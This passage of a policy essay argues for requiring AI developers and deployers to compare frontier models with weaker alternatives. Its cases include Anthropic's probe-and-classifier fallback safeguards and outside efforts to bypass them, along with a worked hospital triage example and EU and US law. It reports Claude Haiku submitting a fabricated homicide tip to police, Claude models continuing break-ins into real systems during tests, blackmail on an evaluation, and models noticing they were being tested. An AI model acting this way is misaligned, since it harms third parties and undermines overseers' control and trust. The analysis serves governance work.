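On 9 June, Anthropic released a slightly stronger model in two forms with identical weights. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with a system that passes high-risk requests to a weaker fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers them instead. Opus 4.8 had been the company's most capable public model until then.

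Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes how this works for cybersecurity. A small detector called a probe monitors Fable's internal activity on every request. If the probe flags suspicious activity, a separate AI model called a classifier examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether Fable may answer. When Fable is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Companies that build Fable into their own software receive only a reason for the refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

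The safeguards cover four areas:

- cybersecurity
- biology and chemistry
- distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model
- the development of frontier AI models

Anthropic at first hid its safeguards on frontier AI development from users, then apologized and made them visible after complaints, according to Fortune (2026). In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones could be narrower and ready sooner. But while the safeguards were hidden, another company testing Fable 5 on frontier AI development could have mistaken the restricted results for the model's real ability.

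The cyber results show how much difference the fallback could make. Anthropic ran these tests with the safeguards off.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a working exploit for the Firefox browser's code | 70.8% | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Average share of the steps toward a full exploit completed (ExploitBench) | 69% | 78% | 40% |
| Found a new flaw and used it to write to memory, or did worse damage (OSS-Fuzz) | 31.1% | 32.4% | 18.2% |
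| Reproduced a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 83.1% | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Sending a request to Opus 4.8 instead of a model at Mythos 5's level cuts the success rate by about 80 percentage points on the Firefox test but by less than 6 on CyberGym. So the weaker model is much safer for some tasks but hardly safer for others.

The system card has no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. Anthropic reasoned that the safeguards trigger so consistently on these tests that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the safeguards triggered in 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. The inference is reasonable, but a published score would have shown whether Fable 5 got further before the switch to Opus 4.8 than Opus 4.8 would have.

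A weaker model can be easier to misuse. When Anthropic tested an automated attacker on a set of mostly simple hacking tasks, the attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of them, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. But an attacker who did get past Fable's safeguards would have a much more capable model. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward bypassing them in a few days of testing, although no tester had found a way to unlock most of Fable's hacking abilities at once.

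The fallback also offers no protection if the weights are stolen. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced government could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Canceling the release would not have removed this risk, because the weights already existed. Anthropic could have avoided it only by choosing a less capable model before training.

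### How often the fallback triggers

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. It admitted that they sometimes caught harmless requests but did not say how often. The system card reports that Fable 5 refused 0.49 percent of harmless questions on sensitive subjects in Anthropic's main app. This figure probably doesn't measure how often the safeguards caught harmless requests, because a question that Opus 4.8 answered would not seem to count as a refusal.

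Individual users' experiences also differ widely from the average. Someone who uses Fable 5 to write advertisements might never see a fallback, while a biologist at launch would have seen one for almost every biology question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked so that people in other fields could start using it. An update on 7 August reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Most of the earlier biology fallbacks were probably unnecessary, because Anthropic had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests.

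This would have mattered to the benefits office, because disability claims are full of medical records. If it had bought Fable 5 in June, Opus 4.8 might have answered many of its questions. If the office had tested Fable on 500 claims and Opus had handled 300 of them, the office could have learned little from the overall error rate about whether it needed the stronger model. An alternatives record should therefore list which model produced each answer.

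### The June withdrawal

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said its other models would remain available. Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce".

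The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) responds that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tested could produce the same demonstration.

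Anthropic made the same argument that the Bureau of Land Management made about coal, that blocking one source achieves nothing if others supply the same thing. Anthropic had better evidence because it tested the substitutes. However, its tests covered only what the Amazon report described, not everything an attacker might get from Fable 5. Anthropic also ran them after the release, when it needed to defend the model.

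The withdrawal was an unplanned test of the no-release option, because the public had to use weaker models for almost three weeks. Anthropic could have asked customers which tasks they abandoned and which ones Opus 4.8 did just as well, but its account of the episode includes no such data. Such data would have been weak evidence anyway, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and few could have come to depend on it. The Glasswing partners probably lost even less, because the order did not cover Mythos Preview, which was nearly as good at most cyber tasks.

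Still, the episode shows that a company hosting its own model can withdraw it at very short notice, and that keeping an older model in service makes the withdrawal less disruptive.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also catch more harmless coding requests. rentierdigital, a personal blog, described an outside test from the day after the model's return in which 9 of 12 debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8. The testers scored each of these as zero, and Fable's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. A dozen tasks is a very small sample, and the zeros make the fall look worse than it was for users, who would still have received an answer from Opus 4.8. The result suggests that the overall rate of less than 5 percent was a poor guide for programmers by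 July.

### When the weaker model catches up

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the company did not train it specifically for cyber tasks. Opus 5 still wrote working exploits in 52.4 percent of the Firefox runs, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in simulated attacks on computer networks, although it scored lower on the Firefox test.

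Less than four months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic put Opus 5, a model with some of the same abilities, on general sale. Anthropic gave it nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5 but allowed it to look for flaws in source code, which is mostly useful to defenders. An alternatives record from April would have needed revising by then, both because the safeguards had improved and because the ordinary models had become more dangerous.

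Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, kept the fallback. In June, Anthropic had described the fallback as the most recent Opus model, and by August biology requests were going to Opus 5. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that cyber requests still went to the older Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, probably because Opus 5 is skilled at writing exploits. A developer that relies on a fallback may have to keep an old model running because its newer ones are too capable. Fable 5.1's safeguards flagged fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but still triggered more often than those on Opus 5. Fable 5.2, released later in the year, may work differently.

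### Removing the knowledge instead

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to make its Kimi K3.1 Pro model less dangerous in another way, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model then scored 81 percent on a hacking test instead of 90.5 percent.

The model therefore failed 19 percent of the test, compared with the 9.5 percent it would have failed with the material left in, but it still passed most of it. That comparison doesn't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro was safer than the model it replaced. A developer can remove dangerous material and still release a model that is better at hacking than its last one, so an alternatives record should include both comparisons. The case of Opus 5 suggests that removing the material had such a limited effect because a model can become much better at hacking just by becoming better at programming and reasoning in general.

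Moonshot had a good reason to choose this method because it publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without a classifier or fallback, so a safeguard like Fable's would be easy to remove. Adding knowledge that the model never learned is harder, although someone with enough money and suitable data could do it through further training. The most obvious safer alternative was to keep the new weights private, which would have let Moonshot use a fallback and withdraw the model if necessary.

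### Reading the system cards as impact statements

Anthropic did not write its system cards to compare alternatives, so judging them as failed impact statements would be unfair. They still contain much of the evidence that an alternatives record would need, and their gaps show what requiring such a record would add.

| Option | What Anthropic published | What a reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|
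| Release Mythos Preview to everyone | Its cyber scores and a warning that wide access could help attackers | An estimate of what the public would gain |
| Release Fable 5 without its new safeguards | A judgment that the safeguards "significantly reduce" the risk of novel biological and chemical weapons | The size of the reduction |
| Keep Opus 4.8 as the strongest public model until the safeguards improved | Test scores for both models, and a likely delay of weeks or months | The risk that waiting would have avoided, and the value of earlier access |
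| Train a version without dangerous knowledge | No discussion in the launch announcement | The likely loss of useful ability and reduction in risk |

The third option, holding Fable 5 back, is the closest to NEPA's no-action alternative. Anthropic said in August that this would have delayed the model's benefits. The June system card describes the catastrophic risk from novel biological and chemical weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model. Anthropic also published scores and customers' praise to show what Fable 5 could do. A reviewer could therefore see that the release brought more risk and more benefit, but not why Anthropic thought the benefit justified the risk.

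Most biology questions went to Opus 4.8 at launch, so biologists gained little from the June release of Fable 5, while the risk of someone getting past the biology safeguards began immediately. The case for releasing it in June therefore depended on the benefits to programmers, analysts and other users. A useful comparison would have estimated how much those users would lose by waiting two months for better safeguards.

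Reviewers would also need the underlying data to catch simple mistakes. In the June system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 had caused a crash or worse on 61.5 percent of the targets in OSS-Fuzz. In July, Anthropic gave the figure as 38.5 percent. The two figures add up to 100 percent, so one of them may be the failure rate. The difference matters because Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8, and a reader comparing the two models would want to know how often Opus 4.8 can find flaws.

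The public also had no chance to suggest a missing alternative before Anthropic released Fable 5, because the company published the system card the same day. Under NEPA, agencies have usually published a draft impact statement for comment before making a decision. Anthropic let outside experts test the model before its release, but it asked them mainly what the model could do and whether its safeguards would hold, not whether a weaker model would be enough.

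## A worked alternatives record for a hospital

A deployer can estimate some of the figures missing from Anthropic's system cards because it only has to consider one job. Suppose a hospital receives 100,000 messages a year from patients, and 2,000 of them are urgent. An urgent message may be a question about parking that mentions chest pain in the last line. Nurses read every message and decide which ones need an answer within the hour. The hospital wants to know whether software should do this sorting instead. All of the hospital's figures are invented.

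### Five options

The hospital states its purpose as "finding urgent messages so that a nurse can respond within an hour". It could leave the sorting to nurses, train a narrow classifier on its own past messages, or buy an older general model. It could also buy a frontier model and either limit it to sorting messages or also let it edit patients' records.

A miss is an urgent message that someone, or some system, sorts as routine. A severe system incident harms many patients at once. For example, a faulty update might send every message in Spanish to the routine pile for a month, or a model might overwrite hundreds of medication lists. The hospital's doctors judge that one such incident does as much harm as 1,000 misses, so for each option they calculate:

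expected harm = misses per year + (yearly probability of a severe incident × 1,000)

| Option | Misses | Incident probability | Expected harm | Nurse hours | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 40 | 0 | 40 | 6,000 | $360,000 |
| Narrow classifier | 60 | 0.1% | 61 | 1,600 | $116,000 |
| Older general model | 30 | 0.5% | 35 | 1,400 | $124,000 |
| Frontier model, no editing | 16 | 1% | 26 | 1,300 | $168,000 |
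| Frontier model, with editing | 16 | 4% | 56 | 500 | $130,000 |

The frontier model without permission to edit records has the lowest expected harm. Allowing it to edit records adds 30 to the expected harm, while replacing the older model with the frontier one removes only 9. The hospital should therefore consider what the system is allowed to do at least as carefully as which model it buys.

The hours assume that a nurse needs three minutes to sort a message, so sorting all 100,000 takes 5,000 hours. With software, nurses check only the flagged messages. The narrow classifier flags 12,000, the older model 8,000 and the frontier model 6,000. Nurses also spend 1,000 hours a year copying details into records, or 200 hours checking the edits if the frontier model makes them. The hospital pays nurses $60 an hour, and the four systems cost $20,000, $40,000, $90,000 and $100,000 a year.

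The frontier model without editing costs $44,000 a year more than the older model and prevents harm equal to 9 misses, or about $4,900 for each. That is probably a good price if a miss can mean an untreated heart attack. The editing version is harder to defend because it costs more than the older model and does more expected harm. Its one advantage is freeing another 900 nurse hours. That might persuade a hospital that cannot hire enough nurses, but the hospital should give that reason in the record.

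### What would change the answer

The result depends heavily on the 1 percent estimate of the frontier model's yearly incident probability. If the true probability is above 1.9 percent, the model's expected harm exceeds 35 and the older model is the better choice. The hospital would need about 156 incident-free years of use, added up across every hospital using the system, to be 95 percent confident that the probability is below 1.9 percent, so a successful six-month pilot would provide almost no evidence of this.

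The purpose statement can also change the answer, as it did at Gross Dam. Suppose the hospital writes that the system must find 99 percent of urgent messages, which allows 20 misses a year. The older model finds 98.5 percent, so the hospital drops it before comparing incident risks. If the frontier model's incident probability turns out to be 3 percent, its expected harm is 46. The older model or the nurses alone would have had lower expected harm, but the hospital's record would compare only two versions of the frontier model.

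A reviewer should also test the judgment that one incident counts for as much as 1,000 misses. If the other figures stay the same, no weight makes the older model the best option, even though its incident probability is half as high. Once an incident counts for more than 2,400 misses, the best option is to leave the sorting to the nurses.

### Setting an adequacy threshold

A substantive rule might require the hospital to choose the least capable option that does the job adequately. The threshold for adequacy would then largely determine the choice. If the hospital had to find 98 percent of urgent messages, it would have to keep its nurses, with an expected harm of 40. At 98.5 percent it would have to buy the older model, and at 99 percent the frontier model. The two lower thresholds would therefore forbid the frontier model, even though it has the lowest expected harm. The least capable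 adequate option is the safest only if the threshold already reflects how much each additional miss matters.

*Toward Sustainable AI Deployment* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proposes a procedure for choosing models for business tasks. An organization sets a performance threshold based on the consequences of error, its legal duties and how well its people or existing systems already perform. It then tests every candidate and picks the passing model with the lowest carbon emissions. If none passes, it should deploy none. The same procedure would work with expected harm in place of carbon emissions.

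They also suggest separate thresholds for different kinds of task, because an average can hide a serious weakness. The older model finds 98.5 percent of urgent messages overall, but its 30 misses might include 10 of the 20 messages a year that describe a stroke.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A random sample of messages would be a poor test. If the hospital tried both general models on 500 messages, only about 10 would be urgent, and each model would probably find all of them. The hospital needs to collect urgent messages from several past years. It also needs clinicians to look for the ones its nurses missed at the time, because without that review the figure of 40 misses for nurses is a guess.

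A reviewer should also ask for:

- the instructions, tools and patient information that each system had during the test
- how readily each system flags a message, and how many false alarms it raised
- a list of everything the system can read, send or change, and how staff would undo a mistake
- incidents and near misses at other hospitals, and how long those hospitals have used the system
- who proposed the detection target, and whether they had already seen the test results

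The hospital should record which option it chose, why, and when it will repeat the comparison. It could commit to repeating it every year, and whenever a supplier replaces a model or the estimated incident probability rises above 1.9 percent.

### Results on real patient messages

The invented miss rates are very optimistic for at least one group of patients. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested 13 tools on 2,000 real messages from patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio. All the patients were covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Three physicians reviewed each message without seeing the tools' answers, and 165 messages were ultimately labeled urgent.

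| Tool | Urgent messages found, of 165 | Messages flagged per 1,000 | Found by flagging as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 143 | 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 153 | 25 |
| Simple word-based classifier, tuned to flag more | 141 | 729 | 120 |
| Any message that two or more tools flagged | 155 | 878 | 145 |

The last column, calculated from their results, shows that the simple classifier found most of the urgent messages mainly because it flagged nearly three-quarters of all messages. GPT-5.5 did about twice as well as chance but missed two-thirds of the urgent ones. At that rate, the hospital would miss about 1,360 urgent messages a year instead of 16.

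The record should include false alarm rates as well as detection rates, because detection rates alone would make the classifier look far better than the frontier models. When the classifier was set to raise false alarms on about 20 percent of the harmless messages, it found only 30 percent of the urgent ones. GPT-5.5 found 32 percent with false alarms on 14 percent. So the classifier was no better than GPT-5.5 at telling urgent messages from harmless ones, even though it had trained on messages from the same service and GPT-5.5 had not.

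No tool or combination of tools identified at least 80 percent of urgent messages while also correctly identifying at least 80 percent of non-urgent ones. Basu and colleagues concluded that none was accurate enough to work without clinicians. They did not report how many urgent messages the usual staff would have missed, so a hospital could not use their results to fill in the row for nurses.

Results on scripted messages were very different. On 41 cases that physicians had written, GPT-5.5 found 85 percent of the urgent ones, and it found all of them when the researchers also gave it similar messages with the correct labels. The same help made it worse on real messages, where it found 43 instead of 53. Patients used simpler language and far more colloquial expressions than the physicians did. In an earlier study, described in *Artificial intelligence in chronic kidney disease management*,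 ChatGPT-4 sorted simulated messages from kidney patients and got 93 percent right. A hospital that relied on tests like these could buy a system that fails on its own patients' messages.

Developers have since released stronger models that may do better, which is a good reason to repeat the test rather than assume an improvement.

### Small models and routing

Small models do well on some other tasks. Yu and colleagues gave six models 520 supply-chain problems, such as deciding how much stock to order. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.699 out of 1, close to the 0.723 of the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two AI judges gave these scores, and one was another Claude model, which might have favored answers from Claude models. But on the simpler problems with known answers, Haiku still came close, with 75 percent correct to Sonnet's 79 percent.

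The gap between the two models grew from 0.019 on the easiest problems to 0.035 on the hardest. Haiku's average score was above the 0.65 threshold that Yu and colleagues used, but it scored only 0.627 on the hardest group. They tested none of the strongest frontier models, so the true loss in performance from choosing Haiku could be larger.

Size was a poor guide to ability. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 each have more than 670 billion parameters, and both scored well below Haiku. An alternatives record should therefore rank models by test results, not size.

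An organization can also use routing, which sends each task to whichever of several models suits it. Anthropic's fallback sends dangerous requests to a weaker model, whereas this kind of routing usually sends difficult ones to a stronger model. Yu and colleagues grouped their problems by subject and difficulty, then used half of the problems to choose a model for each group. On the other half, routing scored 0.733, slightly better than Sonnet alone, with about the same estimated carbon emissions. About 18 percent of the group results still fell below the threshold.

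Unlike their problems, patients' messages don't come with labels for subject and difficulty. A router has to detect the chest pain in the parking question before it can send the message to a stronger model, and detecting it is most of the task. Combining models also helps only if they make different mistakes. Basu and colleagues counted a message as urgent if either Claude or Gemini flagged it, but found no more urgent messages than with Claude alone.

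### How tools change a weaker model

A weaker model can improve a lot without any new training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. One is to spend more computing power on each answer, and one such method let a model with 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting. Another is scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up its work or has several copies work together.

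Letting the older model read each patient's diagnoses and medication list could change the hospital's decision. If the number of urgent messages it misses fell from 30 to 20, its expected harm would be 25, just below the frontier model's 26. This assumes access to the records does not raise the incident probability, although it could create a new risk of leaking private information. The frontier model might also improve with access to the records, so the hospital would have to test both models with the same information.

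Scaffolding does not always narrow the gap between models. Goemans and colleagues argue that basic tools matter less as models improve, but that complex scaffolds with many tools may help strong models most. They add that anyone can copy a scaffold once its design is known.

The same methods can make a weaker model more dangerous. Google's Big Sleep system combined a language model with a debugger and a tool for browsing code, and became the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. A developer that compares two models without tools could therefore overestimate both how much the public would lose by using the weaker one and how much safer it is. The hospital cannot keep its 0.5 percent estimate for the older model if it later lets that model edit records.

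### Whether weaker means safer

A small model caused one of the better-known incidents of 2026, though the hospital assumed that incidents become more likely as models become more capable. On 18 July, Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, writing that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

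According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Haiku falsely wrote in the tip that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description. Anthropic had told Haiku not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost 12 weeks after it was sent, and they called the delay "unacceptable". They found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

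Filling in a web form does not require a frontier model. Haiku could do it because Anthropic had connected it to the live internet and given it a list of prohibited actions that did not include filling in forms. A hospital that lets a small model edit records could make the same mistake, so it should list what the model may do and block everything else. Anthropic responded partly by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, regardless of the model's capability.

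Still, more capable models have caused more serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. According to Forkast, one model recognized that its targets were real but continued, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes behavior like the false tip as significantly less severe than these break-ins.

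This suggests that a weaker model may do less damage when it fails, but it may also fail more often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview failed 0.8 percent of the time on one test, compared with 25 percent for the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.5. If those rates held in real use, Mythos Preview would be safer unless its average failure did more than 31 times as much damage as Opus 4.5's.

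The comparison mixes age with ability, because developers also improve their safety training over time. Newer training can also make a small model look safer than a large one. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score* reports that Haiku passed a test in which the older, larger Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96 percent of the time. But Haiku often said during such tests that it thought it was being tested. Anthropic wrote in the system card, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that it did not trust the results to represent the model's behavior in real situations.

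The hospital therefore has little basis for assuming that the older model's incident probability is half the frontier model's. If that probability is above 1 percent a year, the older model does more expected harm than the nurses alone. A small model from the current generation might be a better alternative, since it would have newer safety training and less ability to cause damage. The hospital should add one to its list and test it with the same narrow permissions as the others.

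## Whether frontier AI law should require an alternatives record

As of December 2026, a developer can release a frontier model in the EU or the United States without recording why a less capable one would not be enough. The main rules for frontier developers already call for other documents, and lawmakers could add an alternatives record to most of them.

### What developers have to document

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under the code, a developer may proceed with a model only if it judges that the large-scale risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, are acceptable. It must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers. The report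 must justify that judgment in detail, list the conditions under which it would no longer hold, and describe how the developer decided to proceed.

The developer must also describe how the new model differs from its other models on the market. The code's examples of safeguards include several less capable alternatives, such as removing material from the training data, serving only vetted customers and holding back the weights. But a developer must add safeguards only until the risk is acceptable, and then does not have to consider whether last year's model would serve its customers about as well with less risk. That question would fit best in the part of the Model Report on reasons for proceeding.

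California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish its intended uses and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A California Assembly committee called this a "very light-touch approach". None of the required documents has to mention a weaker model.

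New York's law is similar but takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad, so the department might be able to require a comparison by regulation. Developers could argue that such a rule exceeded the statute, so an amendment would be safer.

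President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), places no duty on developers. It directs agencies to create classified tests of hacking ability and design a voluntary arrangement with developers. Participants would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Agencies could run the same tests on a developer's previous model to see how much hacking ability the new one adds, but the public might never see the results.

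| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must developers compare less capable models? | Where a clause could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | No, unless they want lighter duties | Reasons for proceeding, in the Model Report |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | The report at release and the summaries on internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No | The same documents, or a new regulation |
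| Executive order | Voluntary | No | The terms of the access arrangement |

All four are aimed at developers. The state benefits office could buy a frontier model without having to write anything under them.

### The EU's "similarly safe" models

The EU code does contain one comparison between models. A developer can choose a "safe reference model", such as one that it has already fully assessed and found acceptable. It may then treat another model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if three things are true:

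- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The developer of such a model does not have to bring in outside evaluators or publish a summary of the Model Report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the code, gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and gives the smaller ones similar safeguards, it can avoid much of the work of assessing the smaller ones.

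This comparison helps a developer show that a model needs less scrutiny, but it does not address whether customers need the stronger model. The same criteria could still determine who has to write an alternatives record. If a new model is not similarly safe to one the developer already sells, the developer would have to explain why the existing model is not enough.

The criteria would need some changes for this use. A model with lower scores can still make harmful mistakes, as Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip showed. The code also exempts similarly safe models from outside testing, and these are often the models a reviewer would want to consider as alternatives.

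### Designing the duty

Lawmakers would first have to decide what triggers the duty. The breeder reactor case suggests requiring a short record before a large training run, then revising it before internal use and release. Under SB 53, a company already counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a large enough model, and both state laws require developers to address extensive internal use in their frameworks.

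Computing power alone is a poor trigger for requiring a record. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher and could miss dangerous models as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. A law could use computing power to decide who must run basic tests, then require a record only where the tests show a material increase in risk. For deployers, the trigger should be how they use the model, such as to decide who receives disability payments.

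A minimum list would prevent a developer from comparing its model only with options that nobody would choose. For a release, it could include:

- the developer's strongest model already on sale
- a smaller model from the new generation
- the new model with its riskiest abilities or tools blocked
- the new model for vetted customers only
- waiting a stated number of months for better safeguards

The developer would still write the first statement of purpose, since SB 53 already requires developers to list intended uses. But the regulator should set broad task categories, such as programming or medical questions, and require results for each. Otherwise a developer could define the purpose so that only the new model meets it.

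New York's new office is a promising reviewer because large developers will pay its costs, so its budget need not depend entirely on the legislature. The EU's AI Office has more power but may need more staff, since the code's drafters wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Independent auditors could also help. An earlier draft of SB 53, described by the California Assembly, would have required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the final law does not require them.

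The current penalties are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's cap is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. New York's law gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. A better remedy for a missing or misleading comparison would be an order to correct it within, say, 30 days, with fines that grow until the developer complies. If the new model is clearly more dangerous, the regulator could also limit new sales in the meantime.

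Both state laws offer another route to enforcement, because they require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. A developer that promised in its framework to compare alternatives would be legally bound to do so. But this gives cautious company lawyers a reason to leave the promise out.

Developers that release models frequently would not necessarily need to write a new record every month. The EU code lets them cover several models in one report if the models' risk assessments depend on each other. They must update a report when, for example, a model gains new tools, and generally every six months for their most capable models. An alternatives record could follow the same schedule, and also be updated when a weaker model becomes good enough for a task that previously needed the frontier one.

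### What the records could achieve

Andrew Selbst, who had earlier proposed impact statements for predictive policing, argued in a 2021 article, *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, that assessments can make a firm think about harm early enough to change a design. They can also leave a record of the firm's decisions and tests that policymakers can learn from.

Selbst expected firms to weaken the assessment's effect on their decisions, because their lawyers would focus on avoiding liability and their managers would turn it into a routine. The records could still help policymakers even if firms changed little, because regulators know much less than developers about how these systems work and need that knowledge to write stronger rules.

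This is a good argument for starting with a procedural duty for frontier AI. Suppose five developers all report that their older models handle office work almost as well as their new ones, but that the new models are much better at finding software flaws. Lawmakers could consider allowing unrestricted sale of the older models while restricting the new ones. From 2028, New York's office must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law, and it could base those recommendations on such findings. The office could compare the developers' results only if they were reported in a common format.

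The record could also plausibly change decisions inside the company. A product manager who has to explain why customers need a model to edit files may decide to leave that ability switched off by default. Outsiders could rarely prove that the record caused such a choice, and research on NEPA has the same problem.

### Dean Ball's case against impact assessments

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, argued against such assessments in Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*. He was criticizing state bills on discrimination, which would require many ordinary businesses to write assessments and risk plans before using AI. Ball thought such a rule could make sense for a bank training a model to predict who will repay a loan, because the bank's old data may reflect past discrimination, the model has a single use, and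 adopting it is already slow and expensive.

He contrasted this with a dentist who tries a general-purpose model for invoices and paperwork. In under a minute, it fills in the forms, designs a system to cut paperwork time by 80 percent, and builds a pricing model that could raise revenue by 11 to 14 percent. Before using any of this, the dentist probably has to write an assessment describing its purpose and intended uses. But she doesn't know what the model can do or how far to trust it, and she can't use it in her business to find out until she has written the assessment.

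Ball expected businesses to respond by centralizing decisions about AI, sending them to cautious committees and monitoring employees. He thought businesses would stick to outdated plans to avoid new paperwork, and useful technology would spread more slowly. He wanted the bills to exempt general-purpose models completely and cover only intentional discrimination.

In an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, Ball compared these assessments with environmental reviews. He thought that both presume a project guilty and that environmental reviews have made it harder to build things in America. But he also argued that the only coherent way to judge an algorithm is to ask "as opposed to what?" and compare it with the human decisions it would replace. An alternatives record would require that comparison and extend it to weaker models.

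The dentist's problem is real, but a law could mostly solve it by limiting its scope. It could exempt her invoices and let her try the pricing model on old records, requiring a written record only before she uses the model to set patients' prices. A commenter on Hyperdimensional's essay made another good point, that a business should not reorganize itself around a system it does not understand. If the dentist cannot tell whether the pricing model works, she has a reason to start with the invoices.

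Ball's objection also applies in part to developers' records, because a developer cannot predict every use of a general-purpose model. But it can still compare models on broad kinds of task and leave deployers to assess high-stakes uses, as the European experience with pigments suggested. Some valuable uses would appear only after release, so the first record would tend to understate the new model's benefits, which is another reason not to make the first comparison binding.

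### Delay, paperwork and evidence

Even a few weeks matter to developers. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days' early access, and that some industry officials wanted 14 days. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed signing a similar order because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead.

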